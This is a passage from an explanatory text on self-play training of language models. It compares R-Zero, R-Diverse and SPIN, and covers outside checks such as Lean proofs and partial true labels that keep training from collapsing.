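Problems can also look varied while testing the same skill. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same steps as one about cars and wheels. R-Zero's penalty for repetition misses this because it compares only the wording of problems in the current batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o check whether R-Zero's new problems were equivalent to earlier ones. The share of equivalent problems rose from 71% to 84% over five rounds. The solver's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1, then fell to 42.9, almost where it had started.

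*R-Diverse* translates each problem into a short program that would solve it, and compares the programs instead of the wording. It penalises the proposer for problems that resemble any in a memory of past problems, and mixes some old problems into the solver's training. Repetition then fell from 59% to 53%, and the score rose in every round, reaching 52.6. Removing the memory lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. The labels were still majority votes, so more varied problems evidently delay the decline. But the five rounds included only 75 solver updates, far fewer than the 1,000 steps after which the most stable runs of He and colleagues collapsed.

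### An end point outside the contest

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use self-play with a fixed target, a set of human-written answers to questions. In each round of their method, SPIN, the previous version of the model answers the same questions, and training raises the probability of the human answers relative to the model's own. The new version then becomes the opponent for the next round.

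In the idealised version, each answer's probability changes according to

new ∝ old × (human / old)^(1/λ),

where "human" is how often people give that answer and λ controls the size of the step. Suppose people admit to lacking data in 80% of their answers to some kind of question, while the model does so in 50%. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 67%, 74% and 77% in the next three rounds, and approaches 80%. In the eight-sample example, by contrast, the majority's share kept rising towards 100% whatever the truth was.

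Chen and colleagues prove that training settles only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. The two sets of answers then can't be told apart, so no training signal is left. A tie at this point means that the model has matched the human data, which were set as the target in advance. In their experiment, the average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1.0 together. The theory predicts shrinking gains like these, but they don't prove that the model had matched the data, since training can also stall early.

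The fixed target also limits how well the model can perform, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that perfectly matches human answers repeats human mistakes as often as people make them.

Other outside checks avoid that ceiling. In one study described in *Checking the Checkers*, the majority answer counted only if it came with a proof that the proof checker Lean accepted. This worked about as well as training on the true answers. One model averaged 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with the true answers. In another study, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A proof checker can accept a correct proof that no person has written, but it works only on questions that someone can state formally.
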